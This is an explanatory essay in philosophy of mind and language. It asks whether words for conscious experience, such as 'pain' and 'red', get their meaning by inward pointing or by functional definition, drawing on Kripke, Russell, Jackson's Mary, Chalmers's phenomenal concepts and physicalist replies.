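# How Words for Conscious Experience Get Their Meaning: Inward Pointing or Functional Definition

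## What phenomenal terms are and what it means to fix their meaning

A phenomenal term is a word or phrase for how an experience feels to the person having it. "Pain" is the standard example, and "itch" and "looks red" are others. A speaker explaining what "pain" means might press a bruise and say "this feeling", but could also say "the state that injury causes and that makes you want it to stop". In ordinary life both answers apply to the same episodes of pain, so nobody has to choose between them.

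Philosophers of mind and language choose between two accounts of how "pain" gets its meaning, because the accounts imply different things about the word. On one account, speakers tie "pain" to a feeling by attending to an instance of it, and people learn about its connection with injury and avoidance as they learn that lightning starts fires. On the other, that connection is part of the definition, so a kind of state that lacked it would not count as pain, whatever it felt like.

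Medicine faces a similar difficulty. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, describe how a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain spent nearly two years rewording a definition from 1979. The new wording covers an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles one that is, so it includes patients who feel pain although nobody can find damage. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the task force consulted, complained that the 1979 wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the revised wording requires a link with damage and then allows cases without one. They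 would define pain by its association with nociception, roughly the body's signalling of harmful events, and would let the clinician's finding override the patient's report. A committee's choice of medical definition does not settle what the everyday word means. But some patients have the feeling without any detectable damage, and "pain" applies to them if it means "this feeling" but not if it means "the state that injury causes".

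### Terms, concepts, pointing and roles

Drayson (2015) explains in *The philosophy of phenomenal consciousness* that conscious experiences tend to have two sorts of properties. Their causal or functional properties concern what they do. For example, a pain can guide behaviour, and the person who has it can report it. Their phenomenal properties concern what it is like to undergo them. In Drayson's example, doctors who know how changes in the neurotransmitter serotonin contribute to a migraine headache can use that knowledge to relieve it, but they do not learn from this what a migraine feels like.

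A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking of an experience in terms of how it feels, rather than its causes, effects or basis in the brain. Sundström (2011), in *Phenomenal concepts*, illustrates this with two thoughts about pain. Someone who attends to a current pain and thinks about that feeling as such uses a phenomenal concept. Someone who thinks "what bothers Sarah must be unpleasant", without knowing what bothers her, may also be thinking about a pain, but only through its effect on Sarah. Elpidorou, in *Phenomenal Concepts*, a guide to the literature, describes the phenomenal way of thinking as first-personal and direct. The word "pain" may express a phenomenal concept when a patient uses it and a nonphenomenal one when a nurse writes it on a chart after seeing the patient grimace.

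Ostension is giving a word its meaning by pointing at, or attending to, an instance. In the plainest cases, the speaker points at something in the outside world. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) imagines a first naming of gold in which somebody declares that gold is the substance of the items over there, or of almost all of them. The namer need not know what gold is. The qualification "almost all" lets later investigators reject a few lumps as fool's gold without giving up the word. The namer must also intend the word to name a kind of substance, because the same gesture could otherwise equally introduce a word for a colour or for lumps of a certain size.

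Inward pointing is ostension in which the speaker attends to an experience they are having. Nobody else can follow the pointing, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

A mental state's causal role consists of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. The role of pain would include bodily damage as a cause, and wincing, distraction and the wish for relief as effects. Some ordinary words, such as "poison", stand for roles. Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, but both are poisons because of what they do to a body. A functional definition of "pain" treats it as the same kind of word, as the American philosopher David Lewis proposed for mental terms in general.

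### Giving a meaning and fixing a reference

A description can help introduce a word without being what the word means. Kripke's best-known example is the metre. Suppose someone sets up the metric system by stipulating that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris, stick S, at a certain moment. The description "the length of S at that moment" picks out the length that "one metre" refers to, but it isn't what "one metre" means.

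Kripke tests this by supposing that someone had heated the stick, which would have made it expand. If the two phrases were synonyms, the expanded stick would still have been exactly one metre long, because "one metre" would just mean whatever length S had. But speakers say that the heated stick would have been longer than a metre. So the person who set up the system used the stick to single out a length, and "one metre" still names that length even when people discuss situations in which the stick has a different one. A description that picks out what a word names in this way, without being a synonym of the word, is a reference-fixing description.

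Kripke calls "one metre" a rigid designator, meaning a term that names the same thing in every possible situation in which it names anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rigid Designators* (2006) gives essentially this definition as the standard one. Kripke's test is whether something other than the thing named might have been that thing. Someone other than the US president in 1970 might have been the US president in 1970, since Hubert Humphrey might have won the election, so "the US president in 1970" is not rigid. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon. A speaker who wonders what Nixon would have done after losing simply stipulates that the question is about Nixon, and does not have to identify him in some distant world. Kripke also counts words such as "this" as rigid once it is clear from the context what the speaker is indicating,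 which would include "this feeling".

Kripke also drew a more contested conclusion from the metre example. Whoever set up the system seems to know without measuring that S is one metre long, although S might have had another length. Kripke concluded that a person can know some contingent truths, which could have been false, a priori, that is, without investigating the world. Salmon (2020) recounts in *Naming and Non-necessity* that sceptics doubted that anyone knows the sentence a priori, and that Kripke replaced it with a more sophisticated variant. The difference between fixing a reference and giving a synonym holds whether or not the sceptics are right, since it rests on what speakers would say about the heated stick.

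Words for substances and natural phenomena follow the same pattern on Kripke's account. People first identified water by its look, feel and perhaps taste, but a liquid that matched water in these respects and had a different atomic structure would be "fool's water". People first identified heat by the sensation it produces in them, but fires would still have been hot if no creature had ever been able to feel that sensation. "Heat" in this use names something in the fire, and is not a phenomenal term. The phenomenal term is "the sensation of heat". The account of "heat" assumes that people can already single out this sensation, and the question here is how they do that.

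Kripke also noticed that how people fix a reference seems to matter far more for things they sense than for things they merely name. A blind speaker can use "light" to refer to the same phenomenon as sighted people do. Yet we are inclined to say that the blind speaker has a different concept of it, at least in a loose sense of "concept".

The distinction complicates the second of the two answers about "pain". If "the state that injury causes and that makes you want it to stop" is a synonym of "pain", then whatever state has that role in a possible situation is pain in that situation, however it feels. If the description only fixes the reference, then "pain" names the state that actually has the role, and that state could have lacked the role and still been pain. So explaining the word by causes and effects leaves open whether they are part of its meaning.

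The definition that Singer and his colleagues suggested to the pain task force reads most naturally as reference-fixing. As Raja and colleagues report it, to be in pain is to have an experience that is similar, as an experience, to the one that tissue damage typically causes. Mentioning damage identifies a familiar kind of experience, and other experiences count as pain if they are similar to it. Kripke held that people pick out pain by how it feels.

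### Matters of meaning and matters of discovery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) opens with the examples "Ophthalmologists are doctors" and "Ophthalmologists are rich." Anyone who understands the words can see that the first is true, but to assess the second, one has to find out what ophthalmologists earn. A sentence is analytic if it is true in virtue of what its words mean, unlike empirical claims, which people have to check against the world.

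A necessary truth need not be analytic. Kripke holds that "water is H2O" is necessary, because water could not have been anything else, but chemists had to discover it. He reserves "analytic" for truths that depend on meaning in a strict sense and are both necessary and a priori. By that standard "stick S is one metre long" is not analytic, even if the person who used the stick to fix the length of a metre knows it without measuring, because the stick might have been longer.

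Functionalism is, broadly, the view that mental states are what they are because of their causal roles. Analytic functionalism holds that mental terms are defined by those roles. Empirical functionalism holds that experiences are functional states, but treats this as a discovery rather than a matter of meaning. Suppose someone understands the rest of English but sincerely denies that pain has anything to do with injury, distress or avoidance. An analytic functionalist will suspect that this person doesn't understand the word "pain", while an empirical functionalist can allow that they understand it but are badly wrong about the world.

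In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) doubted that anyone had drawn a boundary between analytic and empirical statements. "No bachelor is married" is supposedly true because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, but Quine argued that attempts to explain synonymy either fail or rely on the notion of analyticity they were meant to explain. He added that people could give up any statement, even a law of logic, if that made the best overall sense of experience.

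If Quine is right, the two functionalisms may differ only in how reluctantly speakers would give up certain beliefs about pain. Most philosophers have not followed him in rejecting the analytic-synthetic distinction. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, and 1,703 of them answered a question about it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 62% accepted the distinction or leaned towards it, while about 26% rejected it or leaned that way.

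### Learning, reference and nature

Discussions of words like "pain" often run together three questions:

- How does a speaker learn the word?
- What settles which thing the word refers to?
- What is that thing in its nature?

According to the note to the 1979 medical definition, which Raja and colleagues reprint, each person learns to apply "pain" through experiences of injury in early life. This is a plausible account of how people learn the word, but it leaves open what the word refers to. A parent teaching the word relies on the fall and the crying, so the child may learn it as a word for the feeling, or as a word for whatever state falls cause and crying expresses. The way a person learns a word can also differ from the way its reference was fixed. Many people have learned the word "gold" from others without ever seeing the metal, while somebody else may have fixed its reference by pointing.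 Kripke argues that these people still refer to gold because a chain of speakers connects their use of the word to the metal.

How a word gets its referent is also a separate question from what the referent is. People pointed at gold for centuries without knowing that it is the element with atomic number 79, and a chemist can know the atomic number without knowing how the word came to refer to the metal. Likewise, a person might introduce "pain" by attending to a feeling, and that feeling might turn out to be a brain state, a functional state or something that is not physical at all. An empirical functionalist can accept that the word was introduced by pointing inward and hold that the feeling is a functional state.

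The separation also holds for someone who starts from a functional definition. As Sundström describes it, Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong analyse an ordinary concept as the concept of whatever has certain typical causes and effects, and leave it to science to find which physical phenomenon has them. For liquidity, that phenomenon is loose molecular bonding. For pain, it might be some pattern of brain activity, and pain would then be that activity, even though the definition of the word mentions only causes and effects.

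A philosopher may still connect these questions by arguing that a word nobody could teach by public signs would have no settled reference, or that attending to a pain reveals what pain is. But each of these is a substantial claim that needs its own defence.

The main positions differ over what settles reference. Defenders of inward pointing hold that a speaker gives a phenomenal term its meaning by attending to a present experience. Defenders of functional definition hold that a causal role is part of the term's meaning, so that "pain" applies to whatever plays the pain role. Others hold that the word gets its meaning from public criteria for saying that someone is in pain, which draw on injury, behaviour and circumstances. Mixed definitions use both examples and descriptions. Sundström lists one kind, "conditional" concepts, which refer to nonphysical states if people have suitable ones,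 and otherwise to physical states.

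## The case for pointing at present experience

Someone who has never had a certain experience seems to lack something that no description could supply. Bertrand Russell built a theory of meaning around this thought early in the twentieth century. Later defenders of inward pointing keep his idea that people are directly aware of their experiences, and try to explain how this awareness gives a word or concept its content.

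### Russell on acquaintance

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, Russell (1912) says that a person is acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring it from anything else. Someone who looks at a table and touches it is acquainted with the colour, shape and hardness it presents to them, which Russell calls sense-data. They know the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data. Through introspection, people are acquainted with their own pleasures and pains, but they know what goes on in other minds only by perceiving other people's bodies. In an earlier paper with the same title, Russell stressed that acquaintance is not a kind of judgment, since an object can be present to someone without their judging anything about it.

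Russell concluded from this that a person can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything that makes it up. Otherwise, he thought, they would not know what they were judging or supposing. A historian who calls Bismarck an astute diplomat therefore has to think of him through some description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Bismarck could use his own name to refer to himself directly, if people are acquainted with themselves. Similarly, a patient could think about a particular pain directly, while a doctor would have to think of it through a description.

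In lectures published as *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) applied the idea to the word "red", which he took to stand for one particular shade. He held that people can understand the word only by seeing red things. He regarded a dictionary definition such as "the colour with the greatest wavelength" as a true description of red, not as the meaning of the word. People can see that "This is red" is true without knowing anything about wavelengths. A person who knew the physics but could not see red would understand the definition, but would not understand "This is red" as other people do.

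Russell accepted that this makes strict names short-lived and private. He thought the only words speakers really use as names are words like "this", said of a sense-datum while it lasts. When an audience member asked how anyone could argue using such words, he replied that you can keep a "this" going "for about a minute or two". He thought a logically perfect language would be very inconvenient because its vocabulary would be largely private to one speaker.

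Russell's principle is hard to accept in full, since Kripke's example of gold suggests that people can refer to things they have never come across. But a defender of inward pointing needs only the claim that people can think of their own experiences by being acquainted with them.

### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke reached a similar view of pain while arguing against the identity theory, which holds that types of mental state are types of brain state. Identity theorists' usual example was that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. They compared this with the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules.

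The terms on both sides of these identities are rigid, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have occurred without the other. Yet it seems that one could have occurred without the other. Identity theorists therefore have to explain why something impossible seems possible, and the natural way to do so is to copy the explanation that works for heat.

Kripke explains why it can also seem that heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion. People pick out heat by the sensation it produces in them, and something else might have produced that sensation. Someone who claims to imagine heat without molecular motion is really imagining the sensation of heat with a different cause.

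Nobody can redescribe the case of pain this way. If someone imagines a state that feels exactly like pain but involves no C-fibre stimulation, they have imagined pain, because people pick out pain "by its immediate phenomenological quality" and not by an effect it happens to have on them. Levine likewise argues in *Materialism and Qualia* that the sensation of pain is pain itself, so we cannot distinguish the phenomenon from how it appears, although we can do so with heat.

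Kripke also illustrates the contrast with a story about creation. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, whether or not any creature feels the motion. But after creating C-fibre stimulation, he seems to still have to make creatures feel it as pain, since he could have made them feel it as a tickle or not at all. If that is a further task, pain is not identical to C-fibre stimulation.

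Kripke's argument bears on the meaning of "pain" through its premise that people pick out pain by how it feels. If he is right, whatever feels like pain is pain, with or without an injury, and a state with pain's usual causes and effects but a different feel is not pain. Kripke also attacked the view that a brain state is a pain because of its causal role. The theorists he had in mind held that the brain state could have lacked that role, which implies that the very pain someone now has could have existed without being a mental state. Kripke called this "self-evidently absurd". A functionalist can avoid this objection by identifying pain with having the role rather than with the brain state that has it.

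Kripke supports the premise mostly by appealing to what we would count as pain in imagined cases. An analytic functionalist can reply that a state feels like pain only if it has the right role, in which case the imagined cases are not what they seem. The premise is also weaker than the conclusion about brains, since someone could accept that people pick out pain by how it feels and look for a different explanation of why pain and brain activity seem separable. Kripke himself wrote that the failure of the usual analogies does not prove that other moves are unavailable.

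### What Mary gains

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson devised cases in which someone has every relevant description and still seems to be missing something. The first case is about Fred, who can sort ripe tomatoes into two groups, then sort them into the same groups again after someone shuffles them out of his sight. Fred explains that he sees two colours where other people see one, and that they differ as much as yellow and blue. Scientists might find out everything about his eyes, brain and behaviour without finding out what the extra colour is like. If surgeons could then transplant Fred's optical system into other people, many would be very interested in having the experience at last.

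Jackson's more famous case involves only ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black and white room, through a black and white television. She learns all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and use words like "red". When she leaves the room, or somebody gives her a colour television, it seems obvious that she will learn something about people's experience of the world. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical information, is false.

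In his 1986 restatement, reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), Jackson explicitly includes facts about functional roles in the physical information Mary has. So before her release she knows what typically causes an experience of red and how it affects memory, speech and behaviour. If "what it is like to see red" were a phrase for a causal role, she would already know what it is like. Defenders of inward pointing infer that she lacks a way of thinking about the experience, which she gains by having the experience and attending to it. This claim is about Mary's concepts and leaves open the nature of the experience.

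Jackson later rejected his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that a person could in principle deduce the redness of our red experiences from enough information about the physical world, although it strongly seems that nobody could. In a 2003 paper, which the University at Buffalo page also quotes, he says that Mary enters a new kind of representational state, and that knowing what that state is like is presumably being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. David Lewis had given a similar reply. Jackson's change of mind shows that someone can understand the case and still deny that Mary learns a new fact, though it does not refute the argument.

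### Four concepts of one quality

David Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003) gives a detailed account of which new concept Mary might gain by attending to her experience. Chalmers assumes phenomenal realism, the view that phenomenal properties exist and that concepts of them do not reduce to physical or functional concepts. His companion paper, *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, describes phenomenal realism more roughly as the view that Mary gains new factual knowledge.

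Chalmers separates the redness of apples from phenomenal redness, which is a quality of the experience people have when they look at apples. A person can think of this one quality in at least four ways:

- **red_C**, the community-relational concept: the quality that standard red things typically cause in normal people in my community.
- **red_I**, the individual-relational concept: the quality that standard red things typically cause in me.
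- **E**, the demonstrative concept: this quality, whatever it happens to be, said while attending to an experience.
- **R**, the pure phenomenal concept: the quality thought of as the very quality it is.

The two relational concepts pick out the same quality for most people. But suppose someone's colour experience is inverted, so that ripe tomatoes give them the experience that others get from grass. Their red_C refers to phenomenal redness and their red_I refers to phenomenal greenness. Chalmers cites an argument by Martine Nida-Rümelin, based on the genetics of colour blindness, that a few people may really be like this.

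Mary has the concept red_C while still in her room. She can believe, correctly, that tomatoes cause red experiences in other people, but she doesn't know what quality those experiences have. After she sees a tomato and attends to the experience, she can form the belief "red_C = R", which says that the quality red things cause in people around here is this one, which she now knows. This belief is informative, and to form it she also has to suppose that her own vision works like other people's.

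Chalmers uses a case about shapes to explain why "E = R" is informative, even though E and R both come from attending to the same experience. Jill tells Jack that she is about to show him her favourite shape, and shows him a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is this shape", but he can also think "this shape is a circle", and so learn something about the shape he is pointing at. The second thought would be informative even if he had never seen a circle before and acquired the concept at that moment. In the same way, E means "this quality, whatever it happens to be", while R specifies a quality. Mary could not have worked out beforehand that the quality she is now attending to would be R and not, say, phenomenal greenness.

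So on Chalmers's view, the meaning involves more than bare pointing. Mary could already attend to an experience of grey in her room and think "this quality", but she lacked the concept R. Chalmers uses this to argue against philosophers who explain her discovery by treating her new concept as a demonstrative like "this", or as something like "I" or "now". Unlike R, those words have no definite referent until someone uses them on a particular occasion.

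The four concepts also matter for public language. Children learn "red" from red objects, and then learn to call the experiences those objects cause "red". Chalmers therefore suggests that "red experience" and even "phenomenal redness" express red_C or red_I. The description of the quality in terms of red objects fixes the reference of the phrase, much as a description of a stick can be used to introduce the metre. The phrase still refers to the quality itself, so there could have been red experiences that no red thing ever caused.

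R is harder to put into words. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that "looks red" has a "noncomparative" use, which does not compare the look with that of red things, and Chalmers takes this use to express a pure concept. Mary could also introduce her own word, "R". Other people could then use "R" for whatever quality Mary uses it for, but she could not ensure that they thought of the quality as she does, so in this sense the word would be private. Wittgenstein argued against private languages, but Chalmers says he has found no version of the argument that counts strongly against his view.

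Chalmers holds that people always seem to fix public reference to experiences through outside stimuli, behaviour or acts of pointing, which is a substantial concession to the opponents of inward pointing. On this view, the English word "pain" would get its reference partly from injuries and cries, whereas Kripke held that people pick out pain by its felt quality alone. Even if Mary's case shows that people have pure phenomenal concepts, the word "pain" may not express one.

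### Epistemic and subjunctive intensions

Chalmers uses two-dimensional semantics to state the differences between the concepts precisely. This framework starts from the fact that people can consider a possible situation in two ways.

There are two ways to consider a world where the clear liquid in the oceans is not H2O but some other substance, XYZ. Someone can consider it as actual, by supposing that our own world may turn out to be like that, in which case water is XYZ. Or they can consider it as counterfactual, by holding fixed that water is in fact H2O, in which case the oceans in that world don't contain water. A concept's epistemic intension gives what it picks out in each world considered as actual, and its subjunctive intension does the same for worlds considered as counterfactual. The epistemic intension requires each world to have a marked person and time at its centre, because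 concepts like "I" and "my community" pick out nothing until we specify whose they are.

The table applies this to the four concepts. The third column uses a test case in which the person at the centre has inverted colour vision, lives among people with normal vision, and is attending to the experience they get from a ripe tomato. The last column assumes that all four concepts in fact refer to phenomenal redness, as they do for Mary.

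| Concept | Epistemic intension: what it picks out in a world considered as actual | In the test case | Subjunctive intension |
|---|---|---|---|
| red_C | The quality red things typically cause in the person's community | Phenomenal redness | Phenomenal redness in every world |
| red_I | The quality red things typically cause in that person | Phenomenal greenness | Phenomenal redness in every world |
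| E | The quality of the experience the person is attending to | Phenomenal greenness | Phenomenal redness in every world |
| R | Phenomenal redness | Phenomenal redness | Phenomenal redness in every world |

An identity is informative when the two concepts pick out different things in some world considered as actual. "E = R" is false in the test case. "red_C = R" is true there, but it would be false if the whole community had inverted vision. Mary cannot exclude either possibility by reasoning alone, so she learns something from both identities. Yet the last column shows that neither could have been false once the references are settled.

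The entry for E is slightly simplified. A person can attend to two parts of their visual field at once and think "that quality differs from that one". The description "the quality I am attending to" would not distinguish the two qualities. Chalmers therefore marks particular experiences at the centre of a world, alongside the person and the time.

R is unusual because it picks out the same quality in every world, whether that world is considered as actual or as counterfactual. "Water" names H2O in every counterfactual world, but what it names depends on which world turns out to be actual. Chalmers calls concepts like R epistemically rigid, and suggests that Russell may have had something like this in mind when he said that people refer directly to their experiences. Epistemic rigidity also makes Kripke's contrast between heat and pain more precise. What "heat" names depends on what turns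 out to cause the sensation of heat, while a pure concept of pain would pick out the same feeling whatever turned out to cause it.

### How an experience becomes part of a concept

Chalmers still has to explain how R comes to be about phenomenal redness and not some other quality. He proposes that when a person attends to an experience and forms a concept based wholly on its quality, the quality itself is part of the concept. He calls this a direct phenomenal concept and compares it to a structure with a slot that the quality fills.

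Chalmers develops the proposal through a second character, Inverted Mary. She matches Mary in body, functioning and surroundings, but her colour experience is inverted, as it is for everyone in her community. When she first sees a tomato, she learns "E = G", where G is a pure concept of phenomenal greenness. The two women now have beliefs with different contents, although they are still physical and functional duplicates. Chalmers concludes that, as a conceptual matter, physical and functional facts alone do not settle what these beliefs are about.

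In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, two functional duplicates think about different things. Oscar lives with H2O and his twin lives with XYZ, so their thoughts about "water" concern different liquids. Each thinks of his liquid in the same way, roughly as the clear drinkable stuff around here. If they study chemistry and learn what the liquids are, they acquire different concepts and stop being functional duplicates. Mary and Inverted Mary, by contrast, remain functional duplicates even though they know which qualities they are thinking of.

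To connect the difference between the two women's concepts with their experiences, Chalmers asks us to consider two people who are physically and phenomenally identical, both experiencing phenomenal redness for the first time. Could one come to believe that tomatoes cause R experiences while the other came to believe that they cause G experiences? He finds it far from clear that this is conceivable. He thinks the simplest and most natural explanation is that the quality each woman experiences determines the content of her concept, though he doesn't offer this as a proof.

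None of this should persuade an analytic functionalist, who denies that a functional duplicate of Mary could differ from her in experience, just as they deny that zombies, duplicates with no experience at all, are possible. Chalmers says he is assuming phenomenal realism. Inverted Mary shows what a phenomenal realist should say about concepts, but it gives anyone else little reason to accept phenomenal realism.

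Which quality a concept refers to also depends on what a person attends to and how they think about it. Two people with the same visual experience might attend to different halves of it, or one might form a concept of an exact shade and the other of red in general. An attempt to form a concept this way can also fail. Chalmers describes Nancy, who means to pick out one exact shade in a coloured patch but hasn't noticed that its left and right sides differ. Her demonstrative has no single shade to refer to, so she doesn't form a direct phenomenal concept, though it may seem to her that she has.

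When Mary applies a direct concept to the experience it came from, in a single act of attention, her belief "E = R" cannot be false, because the experience is both what she is judging and the standard she judges it by. Chalmers calls such beliefs incorrigible. Mary's belief would be false in any situation where she was not experiencing phenomenal redness, so it is not trivial in the way that "this is this" is.

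But this incorrigibility covers very little of what people say about their experiences, so Chalmers's view allows for ordinary mistakes about pain. When people say "I am in pain", they usually apply a concept they already had, and they can apply it wrongly. A person who expects a burn may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one. Chalmers thinks this person misclassifies the sensation under their lasting concept of heat. If they also form a direct concept on the spot, it is a concept of coldness. People can also be wrong when they think they are not having a certain experience and, as Nancy's case suggests, when they judge whether a belief is incorrigible.

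### How the presence of an experience could justify a judgment

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, Livingston argues that any view of this sort faces a problem that arose in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s. Its members disagreed about "protocol sentences", the reports of observation on which science ultimately rests.

Moritz Schlick thought observation reports must be first-personal. His example was "Here now blue is bounded by yellow", which a speaker understands and verifies by attending to an experience while saying it. Otto Neurath wanted reports that anyone could use with the same meaning, such as one saying that Otto observes a pointer at certain coordinates. Both agreed with Rudolf Carnap that scientific claims describe structure, meaning the relations among things rather than what the things are like in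 themselves. Schlick added that private experience fills in this structure with content, but he had to accept that nobody can communicate that content.

Livingston finds a deeper difficulty behind Neurath's opposition. People justify a claim about relations by citing other claims about relations. If an experience is not a claim, it is unclear how its mere presence could support one. Russell describes acquaintance as a relation to a thing. But to judge is to hold that something is the case, and no rule of inference leads from a thing to a judgment about it.

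Livingston argues that this leads to a dilemma. If Mary's experience already belongs to a certain type before she forms a concept of it, the account presupposes the classification it was meant to justify. If it belongs to no type until she brings it under a concept, the experience has no content for her concept to take up.

He also doubts that "E = R" is informative. You learn something from "That object is tall" because you already have the concept of being tall and can apply it to other things. Mary, however, forms R on the spot. Unless she can already recognise other cases of the same quality, she may only be pointing at it twice, as if she had said that an object is as tall as itself.

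Chalmers had discussed a closely related objection, Wilfrid Sellars's famous criticism of the "given". Sellars attacked the idea that simply having an experience amounts to knowing something about it. Chalmers rejects that idea too, because he holds that people form no beliefs about most of their experiences and that knowledge requires concepts but experience does not. Later critics argued that an experience could support a belief only by inference, which requires both the experience and the belief to involve concepts, or by causing the belief, which would not justify it. Chalmers answers that an experience can also support a belief by being part of it.

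Chalmers compares the justification of Mary's belief "E = R" with that of an inferred belief. An inferred belief is justified only if its content matches that of its premises, it is connected to them in the right way, and they are themselves justified. Mary's belief meets similar conditions, since it matches the quality of her experience, has that quality as a constituent, and concerns a quality with which she is acquainted. Chalmers concludes that her acquaintance with the quality gives the belief some justification, though confusion or other evidence could outweigh it.

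This reply seems to escape the first half of Livingston's dilemma. An experience can be of a certain type before anyone is entitled to classify it, just as a lump of metal can be gold before anyone has tested it. As for pointing twice, Chalmers requires only that Mary can apply R to actual or imagined cases, truly or falsely, not that she can recognise the quality reliably next week. For example, she might wrongly believe that her sister is having an R experience at that moment.

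Acquaintance remains poorly understood. Chalmers introduces it as whatever relation makes direct phenomenal concepts possible, and admits that this description alone explains little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* notes that some philosophers allow acquaintance with facts, such as the fact that I am in pain now. That would narrow the gap between acquaintance and judgment, since a fact already has the form of something being the case, but it wouldn't explain how a person gets from a single instance to a general type. Livingston finds it very plausible that people are acquainted with their experiences, but thinks nobody has yet explained how acquaintance justifies anything.

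The problem is worse for words than for momentary thoughts. A direct phenomenal concept lasts only as long as the experience that is part of it, or a few moments longer if a vivid image lingers. But "pain" has to keep the same meaning after the pain has stopped. Chalmers therefore relies on "standing" phenomenal concepts, such as the one Mary keeps when she goes back to her room. These are usually less specific than direct ones, and he suggests that their content depends on some mixture of faint images, dispositions to have such images, and dispositions to recognise the quality when it returns. Mary could then reason from "this is R" to "this is S", where R is her direct concept and S is her standing one, because the two have the same content.

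Livingston asks how a concept that exists only during an experience can have the same content as a lasting one, when a current experience helps to make up only the first. Chalmers concedes that he has no good account of how one use of a concept inherits its justification from an earlier use, but adds that nobody has one for any kind of concept. That is a fair defence of phenomenal concepts against the charge that they are uniquely mysterious. But the theory is still much less detailed about lasting concepts than about temporary ones, and a speaker needs the lasting ones to use a word like "pain" from one day to the next.

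## Physicalist accounts of inward pointing

Many physicalists accept that Mary acquires a phenomenal concept she could not have worked out in her room, but deny that this refutes physicalism. They hold that the concept refers to a physical or functional property she had already studied. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls these philosophers type-B materialists. Type-A materialists, including analytic functionalists, deny that Mary lacked any factual knowledge in her room.

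Type-B materialists often use the identity theorists' comparison with heat. They say that "this feeling" and a neuroscientist's description could express two concepts of one property, as "heat" and "molecular motion" do. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau is inclined to think that this property is functional, which would make him an empirical functionalist, though his account does not require the property to be functional.

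Such a physicalist has to explain what connects a phenomenal concept to an experience and why the experience seems to be more than a brain state. Zombies seem conceivable, for instance, and no description of a brain state seems to explain why it feels as it does, a difficulty philosophers call the explanatory gap. The philosopher Katalin Balog notes in her handbook survey *Phenomenal Concepts* that a physicalist, unlike a dualist, cannot treat acquaintance as a basic relation that needs no explanation.

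### Recognising an experience

Most later work starts from Brian Loar's 1990 paper *Phenomenal States*, which treats phenomenal concepts as recognitional concepts. In Chalmers's example, a person can learn to spot a certain sort of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, and may later acquire a botanist's concept of the same plant. Loar proposed that people can similarly classify a present experience as one of that kind.

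Polcyn (2007) discusses Loar's example of a cramp in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*. A cramp is a muscle contraction, but someone can know what a muscle contraction is without knowing that it is a cramp, because they may not know how it feels. The concept of a cramp picks out the contraction by how it feels, while the concept of a muscle contraction picks it out by what happens in the muscle. But when people think about the feeling itself, they do not pick it out by some further property.

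Loar therefore needs another explanation of why the concept of the feeling is independent of any physical concept. His explanation is that people apply a recognitional concept because they are having the experience, and a physical concept because of theory and evidence. He thinks this difference alone can prevent a person from inferring one concept from the other, even if both refer to the same property.

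Loar says his opponents rely on a "semantic premise" that we can discover that two properties are identical only if at least one of the concepts picks out its referent through a contingent property. For example, "alcohol" picks out a chemical compound as the intoxicating component of beer and wine. Loar objects that anyone who relies on this premise infers a difference between properties from a difference between concepts. Polcyn replies that if each concept presents the essential nature of its referent, we don't understand how investigation could show that the natures are the same. This reply depends on the assumption that a phenomenal concept presents the essential nature of an experience, which many physicalists deny.

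Other philosophers, such as Peter Carruthers, make the independence stricter by calling phenomenal concepts "purely recognitional". The concept of red is not purely recognitional, because people connect it with surfaces and correct their judgments if they think the lighting is odd. Carruthers and Veillet say in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that a purely recognitional concept has no such connections, so a person can accept any amount of physical information and still think "this feeling might have been absent".

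Recognition is less convincing as an account of reference. If a concept refers to whatever a person would recognise as falling under it, that person can never misapply it. Papineau raises this problem and adds that two people could recognise exactly the same birds even if one was thinking of a species and the other of a single bird. Michael Tye's version allows for mistakes because, on his account, a concept refers to the quality that triggers it under normal conditions of introspection. But Balog points out in a survey that someone might be wired to recognise another person's brain states in this way. Tye therefore also requires the concept to have the right functional role, which he thinks nobody can specify in advance without using phenomenal language.

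Balog (2012), in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*, raises a more basic objection. If recognition is a causal link between two separate things, a person could form a concept just like that of a present pain while feeling no pain. Balog thinks this is impossible because, in a judgment of this kind, seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain.

### Demonstratives and quotation

John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts with words like "now". A person might know everything that happens in a day and still not know what time it is now. On this account, Mary knows all about the brain state people are in when they see red, but cannot think of it as "this" until she is in it. Attention connects the concept to the state, as a pointing finger connects "that" to a chair. The concept seems distinct because nobody can deduce a "this" or a "now" from an impersonal description.

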